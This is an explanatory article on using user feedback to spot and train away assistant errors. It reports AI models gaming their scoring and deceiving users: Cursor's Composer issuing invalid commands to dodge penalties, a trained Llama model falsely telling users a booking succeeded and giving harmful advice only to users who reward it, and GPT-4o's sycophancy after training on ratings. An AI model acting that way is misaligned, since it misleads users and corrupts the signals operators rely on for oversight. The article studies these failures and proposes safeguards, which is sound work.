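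Yazan and colleagues found that participants who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. Older participants tended to know less about chatbots, but the relationship was weak, and the researchers did not directly test whether age affected error detection. In Ding and colleagues' study, men, liberals and city dwellers were more likely to check citations, but the researchers warn against reading much into this because the sample was small.

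The largest study of group differences, *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), analysed 32 million views of Bing results pages by four million users. Older people reworded their queries less often and clicked on more results, including more clicks followed by at least 30 seconds on the page. These behaviours are usually taken as signs of greater satisfaction.

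Much of the difference came from what people were searching for. Older users more often wanted a particular website, which is an easy request to satisfy. The researchers therefore compared people who had entered the same query, seen the same results and ended on the same page, and most of the variation between age groups disappeared. They found no difference between men and women, with or without this matching.

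Matching left only popular searches for particular websites. A broader analysis controlled for topic and difficulty, but not for what each person wanted. It still showed a small age difference, which was larger for harder queries. Some of that difference may reflect habits instead of satisfaction. The researchers give the example of older people reading more slowly. If the 30-second threshold is based on younger users' behaviour, it would make slow readers look more satisfied than they are. Earlier studies disagree about whether older people do read more slowly.

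The audit covered only English-speaking users in the United States, and there seems to be no comparable study of differences between languages. Detection software could create apparent differences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for instance, excluded non-English conversations from the sample in which they counted kinds of feedback. A detector trained only on English complaints may miss complaints in other languages, and the operator would then wrongly conclude that those users rarely object.

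Groups that complain less can appear to receive better answers than they do. Suppose the shop's regular customers receive wrong answers 10% of the time and react as in the earlier worked example, which gives a signal rate of 11.2%. New customers receive wrong answers 15% of the time but react to only 12% of them instead of 40%, because they don't know the shop's rules. With the same 8% false-alarm rate, their signal rate is 8.6%. If the shop applies the regular customers' calibration to both groups, it will estimate that only about 2% of the new customers' answers are wrong. It would then focus on correcting answers for the group that has fewer errors.

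The shop can avoid this by auditing each group separately. A single random sample across all customers may not be enough, because a group that makes up 5% of customers would supply only about 25 of 500 checked answers.

### Where users can check an answer quickly

Behavioural signals are more useful when people soon find out whether an answer works. A programmer who runs faulty code may get an error message within seconds and paste it back into the chat. That message is much better evidence of a mistake than a reworded question about returns.

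Shaw and Nave's experiments provide some support for this. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes one with 450 participants, half of whom received a small bonus for correct answers and immediate feedback on each answer. That half rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others, but still accepted more than half of it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

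A fall in use can also be a sign of errors when users are able to see them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people create diagrams with an AI tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool.

Code that runs is not necessarily correct. If a programmer asks for a function that calculates an order's return deadline, and the AI adds 30 days to the purchase date instead of 14, the code will run without an error. The programmer will notice only if they know the current policy and check a date against it.

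## What happens when the signals are used to change the system

Suppose the shop starts training its assistant to draw fewer complaints, and the signal rate falls from 11.2% to 9.6%. As in an A/B test, the drop could mean that the error rate fell from 10% to 5%, or that the assistant makes just as many errors in a more soothing tone.

An ordinary redesign might lower the reaction rate by accident, but training on complaints rewards every change that lowers it. A reassuring tone may be easier for the system to learn than the current returns policy. The same problem arises if the shop ranks help pages by complaints, or if managers who get a bonus for a low complaint rate hide the complaint button. These are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

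### Feedback on Alexa's rewritten requests

A system can also spoil its own data without any pressure to please users. Amazon's method for correcting requests that Alexa misheard learned from how customers reworded them. Once the corrections went live, customers were reacting to Alexa's rewritten requests instead of their original ones. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes two errors that result.

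Suppose Alexa transcribes requests for the song "Team" as "play theme" and rewrites them to "play team by lorde", so the right song plays. If the method doesn't account for the rewrite, it counts this as a success for "play theme" and drops the rewrite as unnecessary. The failures then return until the method learns the rewrite again, and the cycle repeats.

Treating every rewrite as something the customer said causes the opposite error. "Play la da dee" works without a rewrite. If the system wrongly rewrites it as "play lady", customers have to ask again for "play la da dee by cody simpson", and the original request appears to have failed.

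The proposed correction weighs the two readings by how well each rewrite has performed. It compares past success with and without the rewrite, and calculates the probability α (alpha) that the rewrite does better. It also measures how closely the customer's next request resembles the rewrite in spelling and sound, on a scale ρ (rho) from 0 to 1. The model then gives each possible step a weight:

original request to rewrite = α

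rewrite to next request = α^ρ

original request straight to next request = 1 − α × α^ρ

If α is 0.9 and ρ is 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.19, so the model mostly counts the rewrite as a real step. If α is 0.2, they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.96, so it mostly ignores the rewrite.

In almost six weeks of A/B testing across six languages, customers experienced 23% to 31% fewer defects with the new method than with the older one. When Amazon kept retraining both methods on new feedback, the older one became less accurate at choosing rewrites, while the new one improved. But the same automatic model of interaction quality supplies the success figures that α is based on and helped to label the test data. People checked those labels, but a failure that the model overlooks could still go undetected in both the success figures and the test data.

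The correction reacts slowly when a popular rewrite suddenly becomes wrong, because the rewrite's long record of success outweighs the first failures. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest giving recent data more weight. Meanwhile, Amazon relies on other checks that update more often.

### Training on users' reactions

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that score well. The score may come from a reward model that predicts people's approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for Meta's chatbot built from "Love" reactions, heart symbols that users add to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Across ten chatbot versions that Meta had not trained on this signal, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of Love reactions.

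The researchers then trained two versions to score well on it, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live traffic.

| Weight given to Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which could mislead an operator who treats short conversations as a success. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

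OpenAI found a similar problem after releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

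Most tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI usually includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in A/B tests, and it had used the same kind of feedback to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore tend to pass the test, even with more users. In its account, OpenAI does not separate the effect of training on ratings from the effects of other changes, such as those to memory, and it gives no figures for factual errors.

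OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination (invented facts) even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change in weighting should help with errors that users discover later, but not with those they never discover.

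A model trained on user behaviour can also learn to exploit gaps in the operator's scoring. The code-editor company Cursor retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% in an A/B test, while 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code. But Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor responded by counting invalid commands as failures, and it changed the scoring again after monitoring showed a fall in edits.

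### The 2024 experiments and later findings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model for its time, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

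The researchers had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead. In a separate therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful advice, while giving the others appropriate advice, so an average over all users would have hidden the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

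Simulated users may reward behaviour that real ones would not, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the results. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on human preferences or a substitute for them. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

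Training with a reward model based on general preferences raised approval of the answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. Evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, so the reaction rate, the share of wrong answers they did not accept, fell from about 53% to 30%. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

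A later re-examination casts doubt on the size of this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. With full passages, a newer model and other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they reran. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

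When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result. Their findings weaken the case that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They are less reassuring about training on customers' ratings, because customers often judge an answer about returns without having the policy in front of them, just as the reward model scored answers without the missing text.

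Other recent work questions how much human approval contributes to flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human preferences and found only a modest overall preference for replies that validated the user, though the details varied widely. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators from five countries in another collection favoured the less validating reply by 2.3 points.

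In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models learned from prepared datasets instead of live ratings, so the results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation. But they suggest that an assistant may still flatter users after its operator removes ratings from training.

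### Using feedback to find better documents

Feedback can improve a system when it helps to find the right information. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FLAIR*, describe a system that does this for Copilot DECO, an assistant for Microsoft's engineers. It stores past questions with the documents that the assistant used and a rating from −1 to +1. For a new question, it looks up sufficiently similar past questions and calculates:

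document's score = average of (similarity to the past question × rating)

FLAIR moves up documents with positive scores and removes those with negative scores. Since ratings are scarce, it also uses questions that an AI model wrote for each passage. To test the method, the researchers generated questions from known documents and ran 200 rounds, each with 20 repeated and 10 new questions. The table shows how often the right document was among the top ten.

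| Method | Repeated questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 57% | 58% |
| With ratings | 75% | 58% |
| With AI-written questions | 70% | 70% |
| With both | 81% | 70% |

By this measure, ratings helped considerably with repeated questions but not with new ones. The researchers knew which document each question came from, so they could check the results without relying on user satisfaction. But they also used this knowledge to simulate the ratings, giving five stars if the search had found the document and one star if not, and real users are less reliable. Tests on real questions are weaker evidence because they counted as correct whichever documents the assistant had previously cited.

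FLAIR leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged, so ratings can't directly train it to sound more persuasive, but they can still promote an outdated document. Suppose the shop used FLAIR and kept the six latest ratings of its old returns page, five from satisfied customers and one from a customer whose return it had refused. If every past question had a similarity of 0.9, the page's score would be 0.9 × (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.6, and FLAIR would keep promoting it. Microsoft's engineers probably recognise bad technical advice sooner than the shop's customers recognise an old policy. FLAIR's rankings also helped Microsoft find outdated documents and missing details.

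### Safeguards

The shop could keep a random 5% of customers on a control version that it never trains on complaints, while correcting known errors in both versions. Like any A/B test, this comparison rules out outside causes. If the signal rate is 11.2% for the control version and 9.6% for the trained one, the trained version's answers could be better or just more soothing. Checking 500 random answers from each version would help show which. If training had halved the error rate, the staff would expect to find about 50 errors in the control version and 25 in the trained one. If it had only made answers more soothing, they would expect about 50 in both. Chance would rarely hide a halved error rate, because the five-point drop is three times its standard error.

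The shop should not use these audited answers for training, or keep using the same set to choose between versions. Suppose it tests 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 10%, each on 500 answers, and picks the one with the fewest errors. By luck alone, the chosen version's measured error rate will average about 7.5%. Auditing a new sample of its answers would remove this bias.

Some proposals build a limit into the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a model that stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce, without being more sycophantic than the model was before training. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high. Both approaches depend on measuring sycophancy or helpfulness correctly.

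To detect errors, the shop needs a signal that it does not use in training. If it trains on thumbs-down ratings, complaints in the chat are a poor choice, because a soothing answer can reduce both. Refused returns are better, since they depend on the shop's policy and the date of purchase. But they too would become unreliable if the shop trained the assistant to reduce refused returns, because the assistant could learn to talk customers out of returning their shoes, much as Williams and colleagues' model talked users out of booking.
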